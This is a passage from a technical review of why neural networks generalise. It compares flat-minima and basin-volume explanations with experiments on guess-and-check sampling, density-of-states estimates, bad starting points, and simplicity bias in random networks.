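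On larger sets of swiss-roll points or modular-arithmetic problems, training did not always find the largest basins. Some solutions learned from more data had larger basins on the same landscape and generalised better. Fan and colleagues argue that the hypothesis could still hold if there are enough smaller basins to take up more volume in total. That is possible, but measuring single basins can then neither confirm nor refute a claim about total volume.

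The same difficulty affects the SVHN result. The SVHN test set has 26,032 images in ten classes, so there are $10^{26{,}032}$ ways to label it, nearly all of them about as inaccurate as guessing. Even if each good basin were $10^{10{,}000}$ times larger than each poor one, the poor basins would fill more space in total if they were more than $10^{10{,}000}$ times as numerous. Nobody has counted the basins, so the measured gap shows only that an individual poor minimum of this kind is hard to hit at random, not that poor minima as a whole are hard to hit.

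Pakman and colleagues define the hypothesis in terms of the total volume of weights that fit the training data and generalise well, whereas Scherlis and Belrose, and Fan and colleagues, study the regions around particular trained networks. Guess-and-check and density-of-states methods measure the total volume more directly.

### Whether flat minima generalise better

The idea that flat minima generalise better goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s. One argument for it is that if small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, one can store the weights with fewer digits, and a model with a short description is less likely to have memorised accidental details. The wide-margin argument of Huang and colleagues leads to the same prediction.

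Linear regression is a simple counterexample to any general rule that good solutions are flatter than poor ones. Its Hessian is the same everywhere, so all interpolating solutions are equally flat. In the earlier two-weight example, the good solution $(1,1)$ and the poor solution $(6,-4)$ have the same curvature. Wu and colleagues accept this for linear models but argue that deep networks differ because their good and poor solutions lie in valleys of different shapes.

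Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks and found some settings in which flat solutions provably generalise and others in which some of the flattest solutions do not. In the second kind of setting, algorithms that seek flatness sometimes fail and sometimes still find solutions that generalise, so something other than flatness must sometimes explain their success.

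*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested sharpness measures designed to be unaffected by rescaling, on networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned pretrained models. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate, and these settings could help or harm generalisation depending on the task. In several cases, sharper minima did better on data unlike the training set.

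Flatter solutions often generalise better when the training data stays the same and only the optimiser changes. Fan and colleagues found larger basins and better accuracy both with smaller batches and with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights. These findings are compatible with their results on dataset size, because changing the optimiser and adding data improve a network in different ways.

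Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found a similar reversal when they compared networks trained with different regularisation. They trained ResNet, VGG and vision Transformer networks on small photographs, with and without weight decay, data augmentation or SAM. Among networks trained without any of these, flatter solutions had smaller gaps between training and test performance. But the regularised networks were often sharper and also generalised better.

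Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness partly reflects how precise a function the network has learned. Huang and colleagues had placed two classes on rings and narrowed the space between them until only a circular boundary very close to the points could separate them. Their network failed to find this boundary, which they took as evidence that training avoids sharp solutions. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that networks could learn tight boundaries and generalise perfectly in similar two-class problems, although this took more training. These solutions were sharper because the task required a boundary close to the data.

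The two sides also disagree about grokking. Fan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on modular arithmetic for up to 5,000 epochs. The volume of its basin fell steadily throughout, including the long period before test accuracy began to rise. They note that networks compress well after grokking, so a solution can be simple without being flat.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a small Transformer on the same kind of task. They measured the relative flatness of the last hidden layer's outgoing weights, which is low when the solution is flat. The measure multiplies curvature by the squared size of the weights, so rescaling the layers leaves it unchanged. In the two-weight ReLU example, the curvature for $a$ is $b^2$, so the measure is $a^2b^2$, which equals 1 at both settings.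 The measured value stayed high while the Transformer memorised its training examples and dropped sharply when it began to generalise.

To test for a causal link between flatness and generalisation, Han, Adilova and colleagues added a penalty that pushed networks away from flat solutions. It delayed generalisation in image classifiers and pretrained language models that do not normally show a delay. They conclude that relative flatness may be necessary for generalisation but is not sufficient, because the features a network learns must also represent new data well. The penalty could have slowed useful learning in some other way, so the delay alone does not prove that flatness is necessary.

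These grokking results are compatible because the two groups measured different quantities. A network's last layer can become less sensitive while the volume of the region around all its weights shrinks. The two groups also used different networks, and neither applied both measures to the same training runs.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defines a form of sharpness that does not depend on the scale of the weights, and argues that minibatch noise makes SGD favour minima that are flat in this sense. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this measure tracked generalisation across optimisers, batch sizes and learning rates where ordinary sharpness did not. But the estimate used in practice is not exactly invariant to rescaling, so it only partly solves the problem that Dinh and colleagues identified.

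## Finding solutions without gradient descent

One way to test the volume hypothesis is to pick weights at random from the part of weight space that fits the training data. Measuring single basins cannot settle the question, because nobody knows how many basins there are, but this test does not require counting them. If good solutions fill most of the part that fits the data, the random weights should usually generalise well, even though no training algorithm chose them. If volume alone explains why trained networks generalise, the random weights should do about as well as the trained ones.

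### Guess-and-check

Guess-and-check is the simplest way to pick such weights. It draws all the weights of a network at random, checks whether the network fits every training example, and starts again if it does not. Let $\mu_0$ be the probability of landing in a region under the starting distribution, $F$ the set of weights that fit the training data, and $G$ the set of weights that generalise well. The probability that guess-and-check returns a good solution is then

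$$P(G\mid F)=\frac{\mu_0(G\cap F)}{\mu_0(F)}.$$

The good solutions' share of the total fitting volume includes every basin, however small, unlike an estimate of local basin volume. Comparing the accuracy of solutions found without gradient descent with chance shows how much the architecture and the data achieve on their own, and comparing it with the accuracy of SGD shows how much training adds.

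The drawback is the number of draws required. If one draw in a million fits the data, finding a solution takes a million draws on average. A function that assigned one of two labels to each image at random would fit $n$ examples with probability $2^{-n}$, which is one in 65,536 for 16 examples and about one in 4.3 billion for 32. With ten classes, fitting 32 examples would take $10^{32}$ draws on average, and fitting the full CIFAR-10 training set would take $10^{50{,}000}$.

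Random networks can fit real data more easily than random functions can, because they tend to give similar images the same label. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used guess-and-check to fit 128 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. Random functions would have needed about $3\times10^{38}$ draws, so random networks must be far more likely to separate these two digits. With only a few examples, however, random networks can be less likely to fit than random functions, because many of them give every image the same label. Apart from a few larger runs on easy tasks, Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and two classes.

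### The dispute over small image tasks

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks with guess-and-check and other methods that do not follow the gradient. They first confirmed that minima that generalise poorly exist in a toy problem, by training small networks to fit 11 examples and fail on five others. On small training sets, where gradient-free methods were practical, these methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. They concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser.

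Peleg and Hein attribute much of this agreement to a poor initialisation for SGD. They repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network, using eight images of zeros and eight of sevens from MNIST. For each method they collected 2,000 networks that fitted all 16 images, and tested them on 2,008 other images. SGD ran for 60 epochs with a fixed learning rate, without weight decay or data augmentation.

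With every starting weight drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, as Chiang and colleagues had done, guess-and-check solutions averaged 82.8% test accuracy and SGD solutions 83.6%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that gives smaller weights in wider layers, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check accuracy stayed about the same.

The scale matters only for SGD. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network without bias terms changes its loss but none of its classifications, so guess-and-check accepts the same networks as before. SGD depends on the loss. If the correct class leads the other by $m$, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the gradient is proportional to

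$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

For $m=10$ this factor is about 0.00005, so the example hardly changes the weights. Shrinking the weights in all five layers of LeNet by a factor of 5 divides $m$ by $5^5=3{,}125$. The factor is then almost 0.5, even though the network still classifies every image the same way. With the larger weights, SGD nearly stops once it has fitted the examples, and leaves some of them very close to the decision boundary.

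Peleg and Hein also used 500 guess-and-check solutions as starting points for SGD. These networks already classified all the training images correctly and had a mean test accuracy of 82.5%. Training raised the mean to 95%, about the same as from an ordinary random start. The cross-entropy gradient is nonzero even when a network classifies every training example correctly, and with moderate weights it is still large enough to widen the margins. SGD can therefore move from a typical random solution to one that generalises better.

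The result for zeros and sevens partly supports both sides. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so random weights that fit the 16 images achieve about 33 of the 46 percentage points by which SGD beats chance. But their error rate is more than four times that of SGD, 17.2% compared with 3.7%. The architecture and the images account for much of the generalisation, but volume alone does not account for the rest.

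Chiang and colleagues did not rely only on average accuracy. They grouped networks by a normalised loss and compared guess-and-check with SGD inside each group. Some normalisation is necessary because the loss also depends on the scale of the weights. If $g(x)$ is the difference between the outputs for the two classes, Chiang and colleagues used

$$\frac{g(x)}{\prod_l\lVert W_l\rVert_F},$$

where $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$. Peleg and Hein divide instead by the largest gradient of $g$ with respect to the input, taken over all training and test images. Their measure is closer to the actual distance between an image and the decision boundary.

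The choice of normalisation affects comparisons between networks of different widths. A layer that passes $k$ numbers on unchanged has a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt k$, which is 2 for $k=4$ and 10 for $k=100$. Under the normalisation of Chiang and colleagues, the wider layer therefore makes the same margin look five times smaller. A wide network needs a larger real margin than a narrow one to fall in the same group, which favours wide networks. Chiang and colleagues found that guess-and-check improved with width inside a group, and took this as evidence that widening a network increases the volume of good minima. Peleg and Hein used their own normalisation and found that it got worse with width. They therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

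Comparing methods within a group is also difficult because properly initialised SGD reaches much lower normalised losses than guess-and-check, so few groups contain typical solutions from both methods.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, using pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each setting, they averaged results over 100 networks that fitted the data, for each of four training sets. The LeNet versions for MNIST ranged from 269 to 43,746 weights. Wider networks were more accurate when trained with SGD, but the accuracy of guess-and-check hardly changed, except for a slight rise among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability that a random network fitted the data also stayed nearly constant. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD, not the architecture.

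Good solutions exist even in the narrowest networks. When Peleg and Hein trained such a network on 400 examples, it fitted all of them and did much better on new images. Its weights therefore also fit any subset of the 400, but SGD did not find weights like these when given only a subset.

Adding layers always made guess-and-check less accurate, and it either made SGD less accurate or left it about the same. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the data by chance. Since both methods followed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attribute the drop in accuracy to the architecture. They limit this claim to small training sets, because deeper networks often generalise better when they have enough data. The runs with 128 images of zeros and sevens showed the same trends for width and depth, but this task is unusually easy.

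### Proofs for matrix factorisation

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that the success of guess-and-check can depend on the shape of the network. Their task is to recover an unknown matrix $W^*$ from fewer measurements than it has entries. Each measurement multiplies the entries of $W^*$ by known numbers and adds up the results:

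$$y_i=\langle A_i,W^*\rangle .$$

Recovery is possible only if $W^*$ has some simple structure, usually assumed to be low rank. A matrix has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row. Suppose $W^*$ is 2-by-2 and three of its entries are known to be 1. Without an assumption about rank, the fourth could be anything, but if the rank is one, it must also be 1.

The model that Alexander and colleagues study is a product of weight matrices:

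$$W=W_d\,\sigma\big(W_{d-1}\,\sigma(W_{d-2}\cdots\sigma(W_1))\big).$$

Here $d$ is the depth, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $k$ is the width, the number of hidden units in each layer. The width is large enough for $W$ to have any rank, so the model can fit the measurements without recovering $W^*$. The test error is the average squared error on new measurements that are perpendicular to all the training measurements, and so unaffected by them.

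Their first theorem covers activations with $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$, such as the identity, tanh or sine. As the width grows, the probability that a guess-and-check solution has a test error below a given threshold approaches the probability for a single random draw that ignores the training data. In the limit, fitting the data therefore gives no benefit on new measurements. For Gaussian weights, the two probabilities differ by at most order $1/\sqrt k$.

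The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two layers and no activation. Each entry of $W$ is then a sum over the hidden units,

$$W_{ij}=\sum_{l=1}^{k}a_{il}\,b_{lj}.$$

The terms have random signs, so different entries are uncorrelated. When $k$ is small they are not independent, because entries in the same row share the weights $a_{il}$. As $k$ grows, the entries become jointly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, so being uncorrelated makes them independent. Perpendicular measurements of such a matrix are independent too. In the 2-by-2 example, if one sampled very wide random networks until one had three entries near 1, its fourth entry would still be random.

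In the general proof, the condition on the activation serves a similar purpose by making the average output of a hidden unit zero, which keeps the columns of $W$ uncorrelated. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average is positive and the argument does not apply.

Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues showing that gradient descent can succeed on the same problem, for two layers without an activation. The theorem guarantees a small test error after a suitable number of steps, with a probability that approaches one as the width grows. The starting weights must be extremely small, with a variance of at most order $k^{-27/2}$, where $k$ is the width. For a width of 100, that is $10^{-27}$ times a constant. Together with the theorem on guess-and-check, this shows that gradient descent from a suitable start can succeed where guess-and-check with a standard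 distribution fails. The two results do not compare the methods from the same starting distribution, because the guess-and-check theorem keeps the scale of the distribution fixed as the width grows.

The second theorem, on depth, assumes that there is no activation, that $W^*$ has rank one and norm one, and that the weights are Gaussian, rescaled so that their product also has norm one. As the depth $d$ grows, the probability that a guess-and-check solution's test error exceeds a constant times the training threshold falls at least as fast as $1/d$.

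The proof uses the fact that a product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one. Each matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplication compounds the differences until one direction dominates. If the strongest direction gained a factor of 1.5 over the next at every layer, it would be about 58 times as strong after 10 layers and 3,300 times after 20.

A rank-one matrix that fits the data must then be close to $W^*$, provided that the measurements satisfy a restricted isometry property. This means that they roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices. If $W$ and $W^*$ both have rank one, their difference has rank at most two, and the property gives

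$$\lVert W-W^*\rVert_F^2\le\frac{1}{1-\delta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\langle A_i,W\rangle-y_i\big)^2,$$

where $\delta$, which is less than one, measures how far the measurements can distort the size. A small training error therefore implies a small error everywhere. The full proof also allows for the small difference between $W$ and an exact rank-one matrix.

The theorems show that guess-and-check fails to generalise when the network is wide relative to its depth and succeeds when it is deep relative to its width. Alexander and colleagues confirmed both trends with 5-by-5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements. The test error of guess-and-check rose with width until it was no better than ignoring the data, and fell as the depth increased to ten layers. Gradient descent did well throughout with no activation and with tanh, but somewhat less well with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values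 instead of setting them to zero. Ordinary ReLU networks fitted the measurements too rarely for guess-and-check to be practical.

Depth helps here because it favours rank-one matrices and the correct answer has rank one. It would give no such advantage if $W^*$ had high rank. The first theorem also fixes the training threshold in advance, so guess-and-check might still work at any given width if the threshold were strict enough. The two theorems also use different distributions, because only the second rescales the product.

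### Estimating the density of states

Nearly all the networks drawn by guess-and-check fail to fit the training data. Density-of-states methods, which come from statistical physics, avoid this problem by exploring weight space in small steps and estimating the volume that has each combination of training and test performance. The logarithm of this volume is called entropy. Among weights that fit the training data, the test accuracy with the highest entropy is the one that random sampling would find most often.

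An early application, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), supported the volume hypothesis. Small fully connected networks learned to separate points on intertwined spirals. At zero training error, the test accuracy with the highest entropy was very high, and it rose with network depth.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended the approach to other tasks. They used molecular dynamics, which simulates moving particles, and treated the network's weights as the particles' positions. The published version (2026) reports that high-entropy solutions generally did better than those from SGD and similar methods, especially in narrow networks. Pakman and colleagues point out that the advantage disappeared in one of the examples once the network was wide enough.

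Random sampling can also do better than gradient training during grokking, when a network fits its data long before it generalises. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) compares this to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, because gradient-based training lowers the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck at a poor minimum. The advantage of high-entropy solutions was larger during grokking than in the earlier tasks. An experimental optimiser based on the density of states removed the delay and found solutions that generalised well despite having large weights.

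Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights can only be $+1$ or $-1$, so volume is a count of networks and rescaling layers cannot change a basin's volume. Their base model has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and an output layer. Its 75,958 weights have about $10^{22{,}866}$ possible settings. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of settings that classify $A$ training images and $Q$ test images correctly. The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates $g$ by taking a random walk through these settings.

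The algorithm starts with the same estimate of $\log g$ for every combination of $A$ and $Q$ and corrects these estimates as it runs. Suppose the current network classifies 299 of 300 training images and 6,400 of 10,000 test images correctly, and the estimate for that combination is 12. A step then proceeds as follows.

1. The algorithm proposes a new network by flipping the signs of a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine.
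2. It runs the new network on all the training and test images. Suppose 298 and 6,450 are correct, and the estimate of $\log g$ for that combination is 14.
3. It accepts the new network with probability $\min\big(1,\,g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$, where $A'$ and $Q'$ are the new counts. Here this is $e^{12-14}$, or about 0.14. Otherwise it keeps the current network.
4. It adds a fixed amount, $\log f$, to the estimate for whichever combination it ends on, and records a visit there.

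If the algorithm rejects the proposal and $\log f$ is 1, the estimate for the current combination rises from 12 to 13. The algorithm would then have a 37% chance of accepting the same proposal. Each rejection therefore makes the walk more likely to leave its current combination, and it moves on to combinations that it has visited less.

With a correct estimate, the walk would visit all combinations about equally often, because its bias towards rare combinations would exactly cancel their rarity. The algorithm therefore runs until the visits are roughly even, then clears the record of visits and halves $\log f$ to make finer corrections. Pakman and colleagues started with $\log f=1$ and stopped when it had fallen to $2^{-17}$. The estimates are correct only up to a common factor, so they give only the relative numbers of networks.

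To save time, Pakman and colleagues ran several walks in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy and swapped networks between neighbouring walks. They counted only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a range of ten percentage points. They chose that range by trial and error to include the peak, so the method could miss a second peak outside it. Even with parallel walks, the runs with 300 or 600 training images took 274 to 645 hours each.

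### Random sampling and gradient descent as the data grow

Pakman and colleagues compared random sampling with gradient descent on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. A weight that can only be $+1$ or $-1$ cannot change in small steps, so their gradient method updates a real-valued copy of each weight and uses only the copy's sign in the network. The table gives the base model's test accuracy on MNIST. For random sampling, this is the accuracy with the most fitting networks, and gradient descent uses the full training set at every step. The last column gives the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

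| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |

Random sampling improves greatly with more data, and at 600 images its accuracy is far above the 10% expected from guessing. The gap in accuracy between it and gradient descent falls by more than half, though part of this narrowing is unavoidable because both methods are approaching 100%. The ratio of random sampling's error rate to gradient descent's is higher at 600 images than at 30. This ratio also rose for the deeper and wider models on MNIST, but fell for all three models on Fashion-MNIST. Whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more data therefore depends partly on the measure used.

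The accuracy gap in points between random sampling and gradient training does not always narrow with more images. It shrank between 30 and 300 images in every comparison. Between 300 and 600, the gap to full-batch gradient descent grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper model on MNIST. The gap to SGD grew slightly for the same model and for the base and deeper models on Fashion-MNIST. These increases may be noise, since the accuracy of gradient training varied by several points between runs. Random sampling did worse than both gradient methods in every setting, by at least 5.4 points.

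As the training set grew, the networks that fit it also became more alike in accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm's implicit bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase.

There is a theoretical reason to expect random sampling to improve with more data. Pakman and colleagues describe work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues that treats guess-and-check as a search through a limited number of functions. A simple version of the argument supposes that a random network computes exactly the correct function with probability $p$. Such a network fits any training set, so the probability of a fit is at least $p$. A function with an error rate above $\epsilon$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon n}$. Therefore

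$$P(\text{error rate of the result}>\epsilon)\le\frac{e^{-\epsilon n}}{p}.$$

If $p=10^{-20}$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is useless with 400 examples, but with 530 it guarantees an error rate of at most 10% with probability 99.9%. The argument works only if random networks favour simple functions and the correct function is simple, because otherwise $p$ is far too small. It does not imply that random sampling will ever match gradient descent.

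### How far dataset size explains the disagreement

Pakman and colleagues propose that the earlier results differ because of dataset size. They suggest that random sampling did badly for Peleg and Hein because their main experiments used at most 32 examples, and did well for Yang and colleagues because they had much more data. In Pakman and colleagues' own experiments, the gap between random sampling and gradient training narrowed between 30 and 600 images, which supports the general idea. But with 600 images random sampling was still between 5.4 and 13.5 points behind, whereas Yang and colleagues generally found it ahead of SGD. Pakman and colleagues did not test whether still more data would reverse the order.

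Differences in method may also contribute. Yang and colleagues used real-valued weights and selected networks by their training loss, whereas Pakman and colleagues required zero training errors. Selecting for low loss can favour networks with wider margins, which would help random sampling.

Width is another plausible explanation. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network helps SGD but not guess-and-check. Random sampling should therefore compare best in narrow networks, which is where Yang and colleagues found its largest advantage. In the experiments of Pakman and colleagues, doubling the width of the hidden layer increased the gap to SGD in five of six cases, but the gap to full-batch gradient descent in only three.

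The studies also disagree about how the size of a network affects random sampling itself.

| Study | Task | Effect of more width | Effect of more depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes of images | Little change | Less accurate |
| Alexander and colleagues | Recovering a low-rank matrix | Less accurate, down to chance | More accurate |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes of images | Slightly more accurate in five of six cases | Mixed |

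Pakman and colleagues attribute their differences from Peleg and Hein to the networks and datasets used, and do not consider these differences central to the volume hypothesis. But if the share of good solutions depends on the architecture and task as well as the amount of data, there is no single dataset size at which volume becomes a sufficient explanation. An experiment that varied network size and dataset size separately, while keeping the type of weights and the training method fixed, could show which matters more.

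The results of Pakman and colleagues may also apply less widely because their networks have binary weights. Gradient training is less direct for binary networks than for ordinary ones. Binary weights also all have the same size, so these experiments cannot show how the scale of the starting weights affects the comparison. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD beat random sampling by one point or by more than thirteen, depending only on that scale.

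## What bad starting points show about the basin explanation

The sampling experiments compare trained networks with networks whose weights were sampled at random and fit the same data. The volume hypothesis concerns only the randomly sampled networks, so it explains trained networks only if training selects among the weights that fit the data in a similar way to random sampling.

1. The volume premise is that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume.
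2. The sampling premise is that training from a random start reaches each region of fitting weights about as often as the region's share of that volume.
3. It follows that training from a random start usually reaches a solution that generalises well.

Plain SGD reaches minima that generalise poorly when it starts from weights that were first trained to fit random labels. This rules out one reason for believing the sampling premise, but it does not contradict the argument, which is about random starts.

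### Two probabilities

The sampling premise equates two different probabilities. Let $F$ be the set of weights that fit the training data, and $A$ a part of $F$. One is $\mu_0(A)$, the probability that untrained weights already lie in $A$. The other is the probability of starting in the basin of attraction of $A$, written $B(A)$. If $T(\theta_0)$ stands for the weights that training reaches from the start $\theta_0$, and $\rho$ for the density of the starting weights, it is

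$$\mu_0(B(A))=\int \mathbf 1[T(\theta_0)\in A]\,\rho(\theta_0)\,d\theta_0,$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If training always fits the data, the sampling premise amounts to $\mu_0(B(A))\approx\mu_0(A)/\mu_0(F)$.

The definitions alone barely connect these quantities. Even if training never left $A$ once inside it, this would matter only for networks that already fit the data at initialisation. If one random network in $10^{20}$ fits the data, all the others start outside $A$, and the volume of $A$ does not determine which of them reach it.

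Wu and colleagues assumed a uniform starting distribution and inferred from the success of random starts that the good minima's basin of attraction has a large volume. This inference is valid for basins of attraction, but it only restates the observation in geometrical terms. Explaining the observation requires a separate reason why the basin of attraction is large.

Huang and colleagues suggested that gradient descent finds minima that generalise because their low-loss basins are larger, and a random search is more likely to hit a larger region. But gradient descent is not a random search, and they ended their paper by asking how to correctly identify the basins of attraction of good minima.

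In linear regression, the sampling premise is exactly true if the starting weights are Gaussian with mean zero and the same spread in every direction. Gradient descent replaces the part of the weights that lies along the training inputs and keeps the perpendicular part. Guess-and-check, which keeps only the draws that fit the data, leaves the perpendicular part distributed as before because the two parts are independent. Both methods therefore produce the same distribution of solutions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) credits this result to Matthews and colleagues.

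The premise fails in the same model if the starting distribution has a different shape. Suppose the training input is $(1,1)$ with target 2, and each of the two weights starts uniformly distributed between $-2$ and $2$. Guess-and-check with a very strict threshold returns weights on the segment between $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$. On the new input $(1,0)$, where the correct output is 1, these solutions are wrong by at most 1. Gradient descent preserves the difference between the two weights, and in a quarter of runs it ends at weights outside the range of the starting distribution, where the prediction is wrong by more than 1.

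The premise cannot hold exactly for every training method, because the learning rate and batch size affect where training ends but not $\mu_0(A)$. Mingard and colleagues used the Adam optimiser to train a fully connected network to tell odd digits from even ones. Its mean test error was 1.13% with batches of 32 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate with batches of 512 lowered the error to 2.14%.

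### What a bad start can refute

Bad starts exist even where the sampling premise is exactly true. In the two-weight example with Gaussian starts, the start $(5,-5)$ leads to the poor solution $(6,-4)$. If each weight has a standard deviation of 1, about 1.5 starts in a trillion have a perpendicular part at least this large. The argument is about the average over random starts, and a rare group of starts can all lead to poor minima without noticeably changing that average.

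The best defence of the basin explanation against the results of Liu and colleagues is that random initialisation is extremely unlikely to produce their starting points. When the starting point is prepared with five copies of each CIFAR-10 image, the network has already fitted 250,000 random labels. Averaged over all possible labellings, the probability that an untrained network matches every label is exactly $10^{-250{,}000}$.

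Besides that number, defenders of the basin explanation need evidence that untrained networks favour regular labellings. Every untrained network gives the images some labelling, and most possible labellings are as irregular as random ones. If untrained networks usually produced such irregular labellings, most random starts might be bad, even though each particular labelling was extremely unlikely.

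Wu and colleagues attribute good generalisation to the shape of the loss landscape, whichever optimiser is used. Critics can object that this claims too much, even if they accept that prepared starts are rare. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet18 from both random and prepared starts, changing neither the landscape nor the optimiser, plain SGD. The landscape can therefore explain the good result from a random start only together with the distribution of starting weights.

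Liu and colleagues also stress that they prepared their starts without the true labels, so the preparation did not depend on the loss that the network would later minimise. They infer that the starting networks had undesirable features of their own, which partly survived training, and that this justifies penalising such networks in advance. The experiment supports this, but it does not show that ordinary starts have these features, because a start that is easy to prepare can still be very unlikely to arise by chance.

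Even if the distances measured by Liu and colleagues showed that poor solutions lie close to almost every random start, this would not contradict the volume premise. Poor minima could be close to every start while filling almost no volume, just as the lines on ruled paper may cover only 2% of the page even though no point is far from a line. Their closeness does show that a solution near a random start can be poor, so the short distance that training travels cannot explain generalisation.

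The experiment is strong evidence against a different claim, that SGD finds simple solutions from any start, because plain SGD with a standard learning-rate schedule did not do so. In some models, the claim holds only if training continues without limit. Suppose a linear classifier has to assign the input $(1,1)$ to the positive class, and gradient descent minimises the cross-entropy loss $\log(1+e^{-(w_1+w_2)})$. The sum $w_1+w_2$ grows without limit, while the difference $w_1-w_2$ never changes. The weights therefore eventually point in nearly the same direction from every start, the one that gives the widest margin.

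This can take a very long time. Starting from $(5,-5)$ with a learning rate of 0.1, the classifier gives the training input a 99% probability of being positive after about 500 steps, but it needs about 110,000 steps to classify the new input $(0,1)$ as positive. Starting from $(50,-50)$, it would need about $10^{44}$ steps.

Bad starts also count against one possible justification of the sampling premise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares SGD to Langevin dynamics, in which a particle moves downhill while random noise pushes it around. If the noise in SGD were the same everywhere and in all directions, and had the right strength, SGD would eventually visit weights with probability proportional to $e^{-C(\theta)}$, where $C$ is the total loss including any penalty. The probability of finding it in a region $A$ would then be proportional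 to

$$\int_A e^{-C(\theta)}\,d\theta,$$

which is the volume of $A$ with more weight given to points of lower loss.

A process that has reached this equilibrium no longer depends on where it started. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, plain SGD still depended on its starting point after 350 epochs, so it cannot have reached equilibrium. The condition on the noise also fails at an interpolating solution, where minibatch noise disappears. With momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, final accuracy hardly depends on the starting point, which is consistent with equilibrium but does not prove it.

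Mingard and colleagues warn that such equilibrium arguments may hold only over impractically long times. They prefer a comparison with evolution, in which random mutation tends to reach common structures first because more genetic sequences produce them. This comparison assumes a typical start, but not that the effect of the start wears off. Results from prepared starts therefore do not count against it.

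### Simple functions and their share of weight space

The argument can also be made about functions instead of regions, which gives a reason for the volume premise. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and simple functions may have far more settings than complicated ones. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* to explain why the volumes of good and poor solutions differ so much, a question that Wu and colleagues had left open.

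A single unit with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, is enough to show the bias. Suppose it outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for all 128 possible inputs exactly when none of its seven weights is positive. If each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, this has a probability of 1/128. If instead all $2^{128}$ ways to assign a 0 or 1 to each of the 128 inputs were equally likely, the probability would be about $3\times10^{-39}$.

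For larger networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues used an upper bound from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of its shortest description:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights compute the function $f$, $\tilde K(f)$ is an estimate of its complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for the network. True complexity cannot be computed in general, so they estimated it by how well a standard compression method shortens the list of the function's outputs. The bound does not prove that a network is biased, because it also holds when all functions are equally likely. For evidence of bias, they sampled up to ten billion settings of the weights in a small ReLU network with seven inputs. All the functions that appeared often were simple, and a curve fitted to the results implied that the functions' probabilities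 range over 39 orders of magnitude.

This bias partly supports the defence against bad starts, because random networks rarely compute labellings as irregular as random labels. It also makes the sampling premise more plausible. If two functions differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude in their share of weight space, training would have to favour the rarer one by a similar factor to reach it more often.

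Valle Pérez and colleagues nevertheless had to assume that SGD samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the training data. Mingard and colleagues tested this assumption by training a fully connected ReLU network a million times on 10,000 digit images, again labelled odd or even. They stopped each run when the network first classified all the training images correctly, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. Each of the $2^{100}$ possible sets of answers counted as one function. For comparison, they drew a million functions from a Gaussian process fitted to the same training data. A Gaussian process matches a network with random weights exactly in the limit of infinite width.

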